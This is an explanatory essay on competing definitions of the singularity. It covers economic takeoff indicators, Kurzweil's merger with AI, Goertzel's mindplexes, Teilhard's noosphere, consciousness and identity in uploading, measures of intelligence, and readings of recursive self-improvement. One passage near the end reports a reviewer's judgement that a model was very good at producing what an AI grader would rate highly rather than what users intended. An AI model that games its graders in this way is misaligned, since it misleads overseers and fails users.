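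Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* turns his idea into an ongoing record. It starts from the indicators in the 2021 version of his paper, including whether capital readily replaces labour and whether productivity growth is rising, and sets rules for judging how strongly each one points to a takeoff. The lab tracks several indicators to avoid relying on any single one, and it treats positive readings as consistent with explosive growth but not as proof of it.

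Some newer theory suggests that these indicators could miss a singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn from the data it generates, and output becomes infinite in finite time once capital can accumulate. Unlike Nordhaus's model, it doesn't require capital and labour to be good substitutes at the start, because capital eventually becomes productive enough to take over tasks anyway. Under this model, finding that they are poor substitutes today would be weak evidence against a later singularity.

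So far, growth figures show no takeoff. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve, reports a sharp rise in data-centre investment but only small effects of AI on overall productivity growth. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

Economists also doubt that fast progress in AI will soon change this. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. That is far below Nordhaus's threshold, but Kurzweil's definition refers to human life and sets no growth rate. Over an eighty-year lifetime, an economy's output grows about fivefold at 2%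 a year and about fiftyfold at 5%.

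## A transition to a deeper form of consciousness

Kurzweil's 2005 definition concerns the pace of technology, but in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he defines the singularity as an event in which people merge with AI. He predicts that nanotechnology will link the brain to "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", meaning simulated brain cells that run on remote computers, and that people will gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He expects this to expand intelligence and consciousness so profoundly that people today can hardly comprehend it.

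Under this definition, a singularity requires a change in phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. This is what it is like to be a particular mind, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it. Intelligence is what a mind can do, so machines could outthink every human without meeting the definition if nobody's experience changed.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil treats the merger as one stage in the history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs. In each epoch, the previous epoch's way of handling information gives rise to a new one. For instance, DNA gave rise to brains, which in turn made computers possible.

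| Epoch | What holds the information | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Soon after the Big Bang |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Several billion years ago |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | With early animals |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software | With human toolmaking |
| 5. Merger | Brains and technology combined | When an AI passes a strict Turing test, which he expects by 2029 |
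| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | After the singularity |

In *The Six Epochs*, Ray Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would begin with the fifth epoch and spread from Earth to the rest of the universe in the sixth, as intelligence reorganised matter into the best form for computing. In his 2024 book, he says the fifth epoch will begin when a machine passes a Turing test under rules he agreed with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor for a bet. He considers this test much harder than other versions. Since he still expects the singularity in about 2045, the fifth epoch has to include a long period before it.

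Kurzweil expects the merger itself to start in the 2030s, when people connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to the cloud. He thinks the nonbiological parts of a person's mind will by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts, and that people will have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. The gap between these figures is roughly consistent with his estimate that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years.

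These figures, however, measure computation. Kurzweil explains that extra layers of neocortex would help people think by making more complex and abstract ideas possible. The claim that consciousness would expand too depends on his further view that information is the basis of consciousness. A reader who rejects that view could accept all the dates and numbers and still doubt that a merged person would experience more than people do now.

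### Keeping up with the change

Kurzweil says he chose the word "singularity" because people cannot comprehend such a shift with their present intelligence. But he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens. As with Lorrey's horizon at sea, a person who upgrades every year only has to understand the next year. Biological evolution could not keep up, since he estimates that it added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years.

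This works only if the brain upgrades arrive before the changes that make them necessary. Kurzweil expects self-improving AI in the 2030s as well, and a few years of it without good brain connections could leave everyone behind.

The biological brain might also limit a person, however much hardware is added to it. Chalmers sees four options for people in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, but thinks they would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the machines' speed and capacity. If he is right, a biological brain with layers in the cloud would be an intermediate stage.

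### Goertzel's global brain and mindplexes

In *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel and Montes (2024) describe the technological singularity as an "Experiential Singularity" as well, and argue that people will have to develop their compassion, ethics and consciousness along with their technology. Ben Goertzel expects early general AIs to interact with groups of humans and with narrower AI programs until the whole network has a general intelligence of its own. He calls this network a global brain and expects it, rather than any single program or robot, to reach superintelligence.

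Some parts of the global brain, and perhaps all of it, would be what Goertzel calls a mindplex. In *Mindplexes* (2003), he credits the name to Yudkowsky and defines a mindplex as a system of intelligent systems that constantly exchange large amounts of information. Each member controls itself and has its own "theater of consciousness", a common metaphor for what a mind is aware of at a given moment. The group also has a powerful control system and an active theater of consciousness.

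A mindplex must be strong at both levels, the whole and its parts, so neither a healthy human mind nor today's society qualifies. A healthy human mind may contain many semi-independent parts, but the whole dominates them. In a society, the individuals dominate and any group awareness is crude. Goertzel has compared the mind of today's society to that of a child too young to grasp concrete logic. A mindplex would be a society so well integrated that it had its own personality while its members kept theirs.

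In the magazine Mindplex, for example, he imagines a group of best friends in 2050 whose brain implants share every thought and feeling by "Wi-Fi telepathy". Members of a mindplex might also put thoughts directly into each other's minds, lend each other copies of themselves to question, or adopt each other's goals for a while. They might even fuse and then separate, changed by the experience. Kurzweil similarly wrote in 2005 that two machines, or a million, could become one and then separate again. He added that humans call this falling in love, but that their ability to do it is fleeting and unreliable.

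In 2003 Goertzel distinguished three phases in the growth of a global brain. In the first, which had already begun, computers enrich communication between people. In the second, the internet becomes a coherent mind or a set of them. The third is the singularity, after which present-day psychology would matter no more than a goose's mind does to modern society. He thought even the concept of a mindplex might be irrelevant by then, so the concept describes the period leading up to the singularity more than the singularity itself.

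Goertzel expects minds after the singularity to vary greatly in their structures and states of consciousness. In *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2020) look for clues in non-ordinary consciousness, or states unlike everyday awareness. They propose that a global brain's theatres of consciousness would correspond to features of mind and reality that such states reveal. These states are weak evidence about a global brain. Researchers can learn something about human brains from reports of unusual states, but they need an independent reason to think a network of computers experiences anything before applying those reports to it.

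Other accounts of a global brain do not require it to experience anything. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2026) argues that AI systems will connect users, cloud platforms and everyday devices into planet-wide networks, and that many people are already becoming nodes in one. Schneider describes these networks as processing information, developing goals and behaving like agents, all of which they could do without the theatre of consciousness that Goertzel's mindplex requires.

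Goertzel also hopes that a slow enough merger would feel like becoming a new kind of human rather than giving way to something alien. In Kurzweil's account, people have to change fast enough to keep up with their machines. If machines improve quickly, a merger that keeps pace with them may be too fast to feel the way Goertzel hopes.

### Teilhard's noosphere and Omega Point

The idea of a thinking layer around the Earth is older than any of this. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who tried to combine evolution with Christianity. Birx (2015), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, finds four main ideas in Teilhard's work: pervasive spirit, critical thresholds, a future Omega Point and a "law of complexity-consciousness", which holds that more complex and organised things are more conscious. Teilhard thought even atoms had a trace of mind.

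Teilhard de Chardin expected evolution to continue in society and its machines. Steinhart (2008) explains in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* that Teilhard expected humanity to form a noosphere, a "thinking envelope" around the planet in which individual minds reinforced one another and reflected as one. Teilhard saw its beginnings in radio, television and the first electronic computers.

The noosphere would eventually converge on the Omega Point, to which Teilhard gives four attributes in *The Phenomenon of Man*: autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence. Omega is the last stage of evolution but also exists outside it, beyond time and space. Teilhard argues that Omega must already exist, because only love can unite minds, and nobody can love something impersonal or far off in the future. He also argues that it must outlast the Earth, because people would not have enough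 reason to strive if progress ended with the death of the planet. These arguments describe what would have to be true for Teilhard's hopes to make sense, but they are not evidence that it is true.

Teilhard insisted that this union would preserve individuals. He wrote that lovers possess themselves most completely when they say they are lost in each other, and he thought humanity might one day achieve the same on a world scale.

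Steinhart distinguishes the Omega Point from the singularity, whereas Motherboard's *The Priest Who Believed in God and the Singularity* treats them as the same idea. Kurzweil's singularity, in which people merge with technology, corresponds to the formation of the noosphere. Teilhard placed his critical point later and identified it with the parousia, popularly known as the second coming in Christian doctrine. Intelligence would then leave the material world for another sphere. He considered humanity's spread through space, which Kurzweil envisions in his sixth epoch, a dead end. Kurzweil expects the merger in less than twenty years, whereas *The Phenomenon of Man* puts an "immense period" between the present Earth and the final one.

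Later writers took up different parts of Teilhard's thinking. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler kept the Omega Point but based it on cosmology. They argued that life would spread until it encompassed half of the universe, that the universe would then collapse, and that its computing power would grow without limit during the collapse. The roboticist Hans Moravec took ideas from them. In Steinhart's reading, Kurzweil holds a weaker version, in which evolution moves towards the human conception of God without ever reaching it, and his six epochs closely resemble Teilhard's stages.

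Steinhart adds that many writers use Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from, so similar ideas do not always mean that a writer borrowed from him. Goertzel shares with Teilhard the idea of a group mind whose members remain persons. For the global brain, Goertzel refers readers to an article by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen.

### What "deeper consciousness" may mean

Writers who expect a deeper form of consciousness may mean at least four different things by it: more cognitive power, a wider range of experience, shared or merged selves, and spiritual fulfilment. Some of these would be much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

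Cognitive power is the easiest to observe. A merged person could demonstrate it in a test by solving problems that no one else could solve. But if a deeper consciousness only means greater cognitive power, the word "consciousness" adds nothing to the definition. The singularity would be the arrival of strongly superhuman minds, as it was for Vinge, except that these minds used to be ordinary people.

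A wider range of experience might include new colours or emotions that nobody has had before. Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, wants to use genetics to change the range, by phasing out suffering and resetting people's moods to "gradients of lifelong bliss". Outsiders could detect part of such a change. Someone with a new colour sense would reliably tell apart two paint samples that look identical to everybody else. An infrared camera might do the same, presumably without experiencing anything, so passing this test would not prove that the person experiences a new colour.

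Brain scans would not settle the matter either. Chalmers illustrates this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who lives in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but does not know what it is like to see red. Similarly, a scientist with a perfect scan of a merged brain would not know what it is like to have that brain.

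If people shared selves, outsiders could measure the traffic between their brains and test its effects. They might show a number to one of Goertzel's friends and ask another to name it, or check whether the group reached decisions that no member would have reached alone. With six friends, such tests could show that they shared knowledge and acted together, but not whether the group had six streams of experience, one stream, or the six plus a seventh, which a mindplex requires.

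Spiritual fulfilment is the hardest to check, because people disagree about what it is. The greater compassion that Goertzel and Montes hope for would show partly in people's behaviour, and sincere reports of peace or meaning are some evidence of fulfilment. But Teilhard's Omega is beyond time and space, so observing people who believed they had reached it could not show that they were right.

Chalmers remarks that nobody has a "consciousness meter". Without one, historians could date the changes in ability and communication, but they would have to trust people's reports of the change in experience.

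### Intelligence without experience

Those people might also be wrong, or might not be having experiences at all. According to Chalmers, the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack consciousness and understanding. If so, virtual neurons might make people cleverer without adding any experience, and a global brain might be superintelligent without being conscious.

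This objection does not affect the argument for an intelligence explosion, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and so needs no view on consciousness. A system that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it felt anything. Searle and Block could therefore accept an intelligence explosion and deny only that the machines had any conscious experience that could deepen.

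On consciousness itself, Chalmers sides with the functionalists. They hold that a system's causal organisation determines whether it is conscious, whereas biological theorists hold that only living things can be. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how neurons could be either. To go further, he imagines replacing the neurons of a brain one by one with circuits that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person behaves as before at every stage, and one of three things must happen to their consciousness:

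- It disappears suddenly when one component goes.
- It fades over many replacements.
- It stays throughout.

Chalmers considers it least plausible that consciousness would disappear suddenly. If replacing one component made the difference, that component could instead be replaced piece by piece, and the same question would arise. Either consciousness fades gradually, or a single neuron or part of a neuron separates full experience from none. Chalmers also doubts gradual fading, because halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while describing colours and believing that nothing had changed. He finds it hard to accept that a conscious being could be so out of touch with its own experience.

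He concludes that consciousness stays and, by extending the argument, that the experiences themselves stay the same. He thinks simulated consciousness is real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

An opponent should defend the possibility that consciousness fades as the brain is replaced. The replacement circuits guarantee that the person will keep saying that nothing has changed, so this testimony is not evidence either way. A biological theorist can hold that people partway through the process would be wrong about their own minds, strange as that sounds. Chalmers also predicts that few people would keep doubting once they had friends and relatives with partly silicon brains. He is probably right, but their agreement would not show that those friends and relatives were conscious.

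His argument also covers less than Kurzweil needs. It applies to exact functional copies of brains, and Kurzweil's added layers copy nothing, since no human has ever had them. A defender could imagine a brain with the same extra layers made of living neurons, and replace those neurons one by one. The argument would then imply that the cloud version has whatever experience the living version would have. But it would not show that a brain with a million times the capacity has richer experience, and it would not apply to a general AI whose design was unlike any brain.

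The dispute continues. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) devotes a chapter to ten features that may be essential to consciousness. According to Will, Mitch and colleagues in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind start from deep disagreement about conscious AI and ask how a society could live with that disagreement.

### Whether the person survives

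Even if an uploaded or merged mind were conscious, it might be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines that scientists upload a man called Dave without harming his brain, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, with a right to his house and his friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could turn the copy into Dave.

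Having the same organisation as Dave is not enough to be Dave. A perfect twin would have the same organisation and the same kinds of experience, but if somebody killed Dave, the twin's survival would not save him. One reply is that people survive as whichever later being is most closely connected to them, which would be DigiDave if BioDave no longer existed. The drawback is that Dave's survival would then depend on whether somebody else still existed.

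The usual argument that a person could survive uploading relies on gradual replacement. Suppose that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with an equivalent circuit. After one month he is surely still Dave. The same reasoning applies to every later month, so after 100 months he should still be Dave, though nothing biological is left of his brain. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one of the steps killed him or that he died gradually, and either answer raises the worry that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain is killing everyone. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards the same view of sudden, destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it.

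Other philosophers are divided on a closely related case, in which a teletransporter destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives and 31% the view that the person dies. Among those who thought that survival depends on psychological continuity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who thought that it depends on the living body or brain.

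Kurzweil's merger looks safer than uploading because the original brain stays in place and the mind grows by addition, but the same problem arises when the brain dies. If the added part has a million times the brain's capacity, the brain's death removes only about a millionth of the total, the same proportion as 86,000 of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a brain today. That is a trivial share of capacity, but the person's memories and attachments might still be mostly in the biological part. Survival would depend on how much of the person had moved to the added part while the brain was alive.

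Complete fusion is a harder case, and making it gradual does not solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Bob slowly merge into a single mind. If no small step ever ends a person, then Ann is the final mind and so is Bob, which means Ann is Bob. Since that is false, at least one of them is not strictly the same person as the final mind.

A defender could draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Chalmers discusses when considering the opposite case, a person who splits in two. Parfit held that what matters is a looser relation than strict identity, one that a person can have to more than one successor. The other option is to avoid complete fusion. Teilhard's union preserves persons, and so does a mindplex, at least as long as its members do not fuse permanently.

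### Religion in technical dress

A merger that defeats death and joins people in a greater mind sounds like religion, and critics often call it religion in technical language. Kurzweil can sound religious too, as when he calls the spread of intelligence through the cosmos the "ultimate destiny" of the universe. He also regards evolution as moving towards the idea of God. Because of Teilhard's influence, the resemblance goes beyond vocabulary.

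People who hold the view answer that it makes claims about mechanisms. Brain–computer interfaces, nanotechnology and the price of computing may not develop as Kurzweil expects, and his dates could be wrong. He also allows for failure, writing that human survival is in question if people handle these technologies badly. But Teilhard was certain that no disaster would end humanity early, because he thought this would make the universe absurd.

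Even the Omega Point became testable once Barrow and Tipler tied it to a collapsing universe. Astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which Steinhart says appears to refute their theory. Because observation can refute it, their doctrine is not simply a matter of faith. Vidal (2021) defends Teilhard himself on similar grounds, noting that one of his visionary texts is based on the science of its time and mentions God only once.

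The reply about mechanisms is strongest for the early stages of the merger, because engineers can build and test a link between a brain and a computer. Nobody can run a comparable test on the claim that the whole universe will wake up. A mechanism may also extend people's abilities without changing their experience.

Steinhart defends Teilhard by replacing "consciousness" with "computation", because he thinks it is wrong to call polymers or cells conscious. He ranks computers by which other computers they can simulate, so Teilhard's law becomes the claim that more complex systems are more powerful computers. This claim is much easier to defend, but it is no longer about experience.

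## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Definitions based on general AI, superhuman minds or an intelligence explosion all need some way to rank minds by intelligence. Without a ranking, it would be unclear what level a machine had to reach, or what had increased in an explosion. Chalmers assumed such a ranking for the sake of argument.

### The g factor in human tests

Psychologists have a good reason to treat human intelligence as one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as defining words and rotating shapes. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called g, for general intelligence, which is roughly the weighted average of test scores that captures the most variation between people.

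However, Chalmers also cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argued in 2007 that g is a statistical artefact. The worry is that the calculation finds a strong leading factor whenever scores correlate positively, whatever the cause. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small abilities, all independent of each other, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then have about 25 abilities in common, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the leading factor accounts for

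(1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55%

of the variation in scores. A psychologist would find a strong g in this population, although nobody in it has a general ability.

Even here g would be useful, since it would help predict a person's score on an eleventh test. But it would reflect the overlap between tests, and the same abilities may not go together in a machine, because engineers can build one without the rest. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, plays both games better than any human but cannot read a sentence. Klainerman asks whether that makes it more intelligent than the engineers who created it. Answering that requires deciding how much chess counts relative to everything else.

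"General" is as disputed as "intelligence". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists objections dating back to 1981 to both concepts.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, denies that even people have general intelligence. In a podcast in December 2025 he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and that the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. According to Fast Company (2025), he argued that people seem general to themselves because they can consider only the problems they can think of. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because the brain has too little memory to search through many lines of play.

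LeCun and three colleagues later developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They think evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around, which is why people find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers walking is harder than chess.

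Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure any other computer can. As for chess, Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

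The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker half of this reply, because a home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited memory and time, could also run any program, including one that learned by trying every possible rule. In a different dispute, Chalmers similarly observed that one class of computing system can contain mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports this claim. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts covers 1,024 combinations, so a determined person could memorise any such rule. With sixty facts there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ combinations, and memorising an arbitrary rule at one answer per second would take about 37 billion years. People can learn a rule about sixty facts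 only when it has a pattern that makes it much shorter to state.

But no machine could learn most of those rules either, and hardly anyone would want it to. The calculation shows that people are not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed they were. The invention of chess is better evidence for his view, because chess is far from anything evolution selected for. Fast Company reports another common reply, that people are still generalists compared with a calculator. That seems right, and it makes generality a matter of degree.

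The two men disagreed less about the AI systems of the time. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level general AI.

If people are narrow specialists, as LeCun argues, machines have more room to surpass them. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Their definition still depends on comparing machines with people, and on someone deciding which tasks are important.

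### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The "no free lunch" theorem shows that when all possible problems count equally, no learning method does better on average than any other. Ranking minds therefore requires counting some problems more than others.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the weights explicit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

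Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that pay out rewards adding up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

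The formula does not mention people, which makes it an answer of sorts to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He objected to Chalmers that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. (Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about.)

But the formula still contains arbitrary choices, such as the programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. Two agents might do equally well everywhere except in a card game and a maze. The first collects a reward of 0.9 in the card game and 0.2 in the maze, and the second collects 0.3 and 0.9. The table shows what these two environments add to each agent's total in two made-up languages.

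| Language | Card game program | Maze program | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| B | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.053 | 0.122 |

The first agent is more intelligent when measured using language A, and the second when measured using language B. For any two general-purpose languages, program lengths can differ only up to a fixed limit that is the same for all environments, but even a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

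Giving simpler environments more weight is another choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Much of what people value is complicated. Even if the shortest program for simulating a hospital ward were only 1,000 bits long, and it would surely be far longer, the ward's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so two agents could differ enormously as nurses and have practically the same score.

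The score is also impossible to calculate exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is only "asymptotically computable", so a program can get closer to the true value without ever finishing. They consider the measure difficult to turn into a practical test. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. This is a fair criticism of the definition as an engineering goal, but a scale can rank systems even if none of them gets near the top.

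### Optimisation power and resources

Yudkowsky instead proposed measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Optimisation power is the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes. One can measure it in bits from the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A result in the best 1/1,024 of outcomes represents 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Dividing by resources means that a system scores higher if it reaches the same result with fewer resources, rather than by brute force.

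There are many kinds of resources, and which system counts as more intelligent can depend on the kind measured. Suppose two systems each achieve 20 bits on the same problem. One takes ten hours and 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, and the other takes one hour and 5 kilowatt-hours. The second is ten times as intelligent per hour, but the first is five times as intelligent per unit of energy. It is also unclear whether money and tools count as resources or just widen the range of things an agent can do, as a large bank balance does for a person.

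If the resource is time, a machine that runs twice as fast is twice as intelligent, and a speed explosion is automatically an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had treated the two explosions as independent, but in his reply to critics he conceded to Hutter that the boundary is hard to draw. His example was a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He suggested separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, then stipulating which count as intelligence.

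### Chalmers's two capacities

Chalmers also offers a way to do without a general measure of intelligence. His argument needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. He suggests programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H. Here H will be scientific reasoning.

Chalmers writes G(x) for the amount of the capacity that a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest amount that x could give to a system it created. G is self-amplifying for people if two conditions hold:

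- G′ is greater than G for people, so they can create a better programmer than themselves.
- In the systems that follow, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.

The second condition is the proportionality thesis applied to only one capacity. If programming ability grows by 20% per generation, it passes 100 times the human level in the 26th generation.

The link between G and H can be much looser. Chalmers requires only that, for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. Scientific reasoning can therefore lag far behind G, as the table shows for four possible relationships. In each, people start at 1 on both scales and G grows by 20% per generation.

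| How H depends on G | H when G = 100 | Generations until H reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| H = G | 100 | 26 |
| H = √G | 10 | 51 |
| H = 1 + log₁₀ G | 3 | 1,251 |
| H = 10G/(G + 9) | 9.2 | Never |

The first three relationships all satisfy Chalmers's condition, though in the third an explosion in programming would leave scientific reasoning almost unchanged for a long time. In the fourth, H can never reach 10, the sort of failure Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle.

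Better programming would clearly help scientists somewhat by letting them simulate more hypotheses and analyse more data. It might help much less with noticing that an established theory rests on a bad assumption. Building a better AI also takes experiments, so programming may not amplify itself without help from scientific reasoning. Chalmers allows for this too, since the argument still works if G and H amplify each other, with high levels of both leading to higher levels of each.

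He is less confident about happiness, since there is little reason to expect the best programmers to be the happiest people. But he points out that design ability might go along with the ability to create happy systems, even if the designers are not happy themselves. Happiness could then explode along with design ability, if the designers chose to create such systems.

The same could be true of wisdom, which Chalmers also expects to correlate less well with intelligence than, say, calculation does. One recent model suggests that wisdom does not automatically come with intelligence. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". It solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's verdict on one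 model, though he reports that most of the feedback was negative. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with, and said it would prioritise that.

Designing for wisdom would also require a way to recognise it. An engineer can score a chess program by counting its wins, but good judgement has no comparable measure, so the engineer might end up with a system that only impresses the people grading it. Mowshowitz thought Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended.

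### The uneven profile of AI in 2026

In 2026 AI has been strongest where computers can check the answers. In November the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same newsletter describes AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

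Data from inside AI companies shows a similar gap. The evaluation organisation METR measures tasks by how long they would take a person, and its chart of the longest tasks AI can complete is widely used to show how fast AI is improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compares forecasts based on such charts with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts implied. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate still grew between June and October, but far more slowly than predicted. Naam blames the choice of test tasks, because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

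The unevenness may extend into mathematics. Klainerman distinguishes finding proofs from inventing concepts. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain which equations such formulas can solve, and his ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman says mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof. He thinks AI's results so far are closer to Abel's kind of achievement than to Galois's. He also thinks standard measures of intelligence leave out the ability to choose worthwhile goals and judge when to abandon them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees about AI's future in mathematics and predicts that within a few years it will be superhuman at the subject, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions.

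### A threshold at all cognitive tasks

When a system's abilities are this uneven, it matters a great deal whether a definition of general AI requires it to perform all cognitive tasks or only most of them.

A threshold that covers all tasks needs no weights, because a machine at least as good as a person at everything ranks at least as high on every reasonable scale. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, easily meets this condition, so his definition works even if g is an artefact and intelligence is not a single quantity. The critics' objection matters more for machines below this threshold, where most comparisons are mixed. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis but often misreads simple requests, whether it ranks above or below its user depends on how much each ability counts.

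The disadvantage is that the weakest ability determines the date, so adding tasks to the list can only delay it. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of reaching the human standard on any given task, and its results on different tasks are independent. It has a 90% chance of passing a list of ten tasks, a 37% chance of passing a hundred, and less than a 1% chance of passing five hundred. If machines had something like human g, a system that succeeded on one task would tend to succeed on others, and its chances on long lists would be better, but the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect that.

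The last item on the list might be as minor as judging whether a joke will offend, so the final pass might change very little. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI capabilities does.

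A threshold at most tasks, or at the most valuable ones, would come sooner and might fall closer to the time when the large changes happen. But it again requires deciding how to weight different tasks. AI might already have passed the threshold if tasks are weighted by the number of mathematical problems solved, but might be far from it if they are weighted by hours of ordinary office work.

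## What counts as recursive self-improvement

People who agree on how to measure a machine's intelligence can still disagree about whether machines are improving themselves. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how AI was affecting research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. Some people would call that recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for an AI that builds its successor without human help, which Anthropic did not have. Anyone who defines the singularity as an intelligence explosion has to say which of these counts.

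### Four readings

People use the phrase for at least four things:

- A program rewrites itself. It changes its own code or internal settings, then uses the changed version to make the next change, like Yudkowsky's seed AI.
- An AI builds its successor. It designs and trains a new system, and may leave its own code alone.
- AI does part of the research. People choose the problems and judge the results, while AI writes code and runs experiments.
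- An industry speeds itself up. Better AI helps to improve software, chips and factories, which all go into making better AI, although no single system or company controls the loop.

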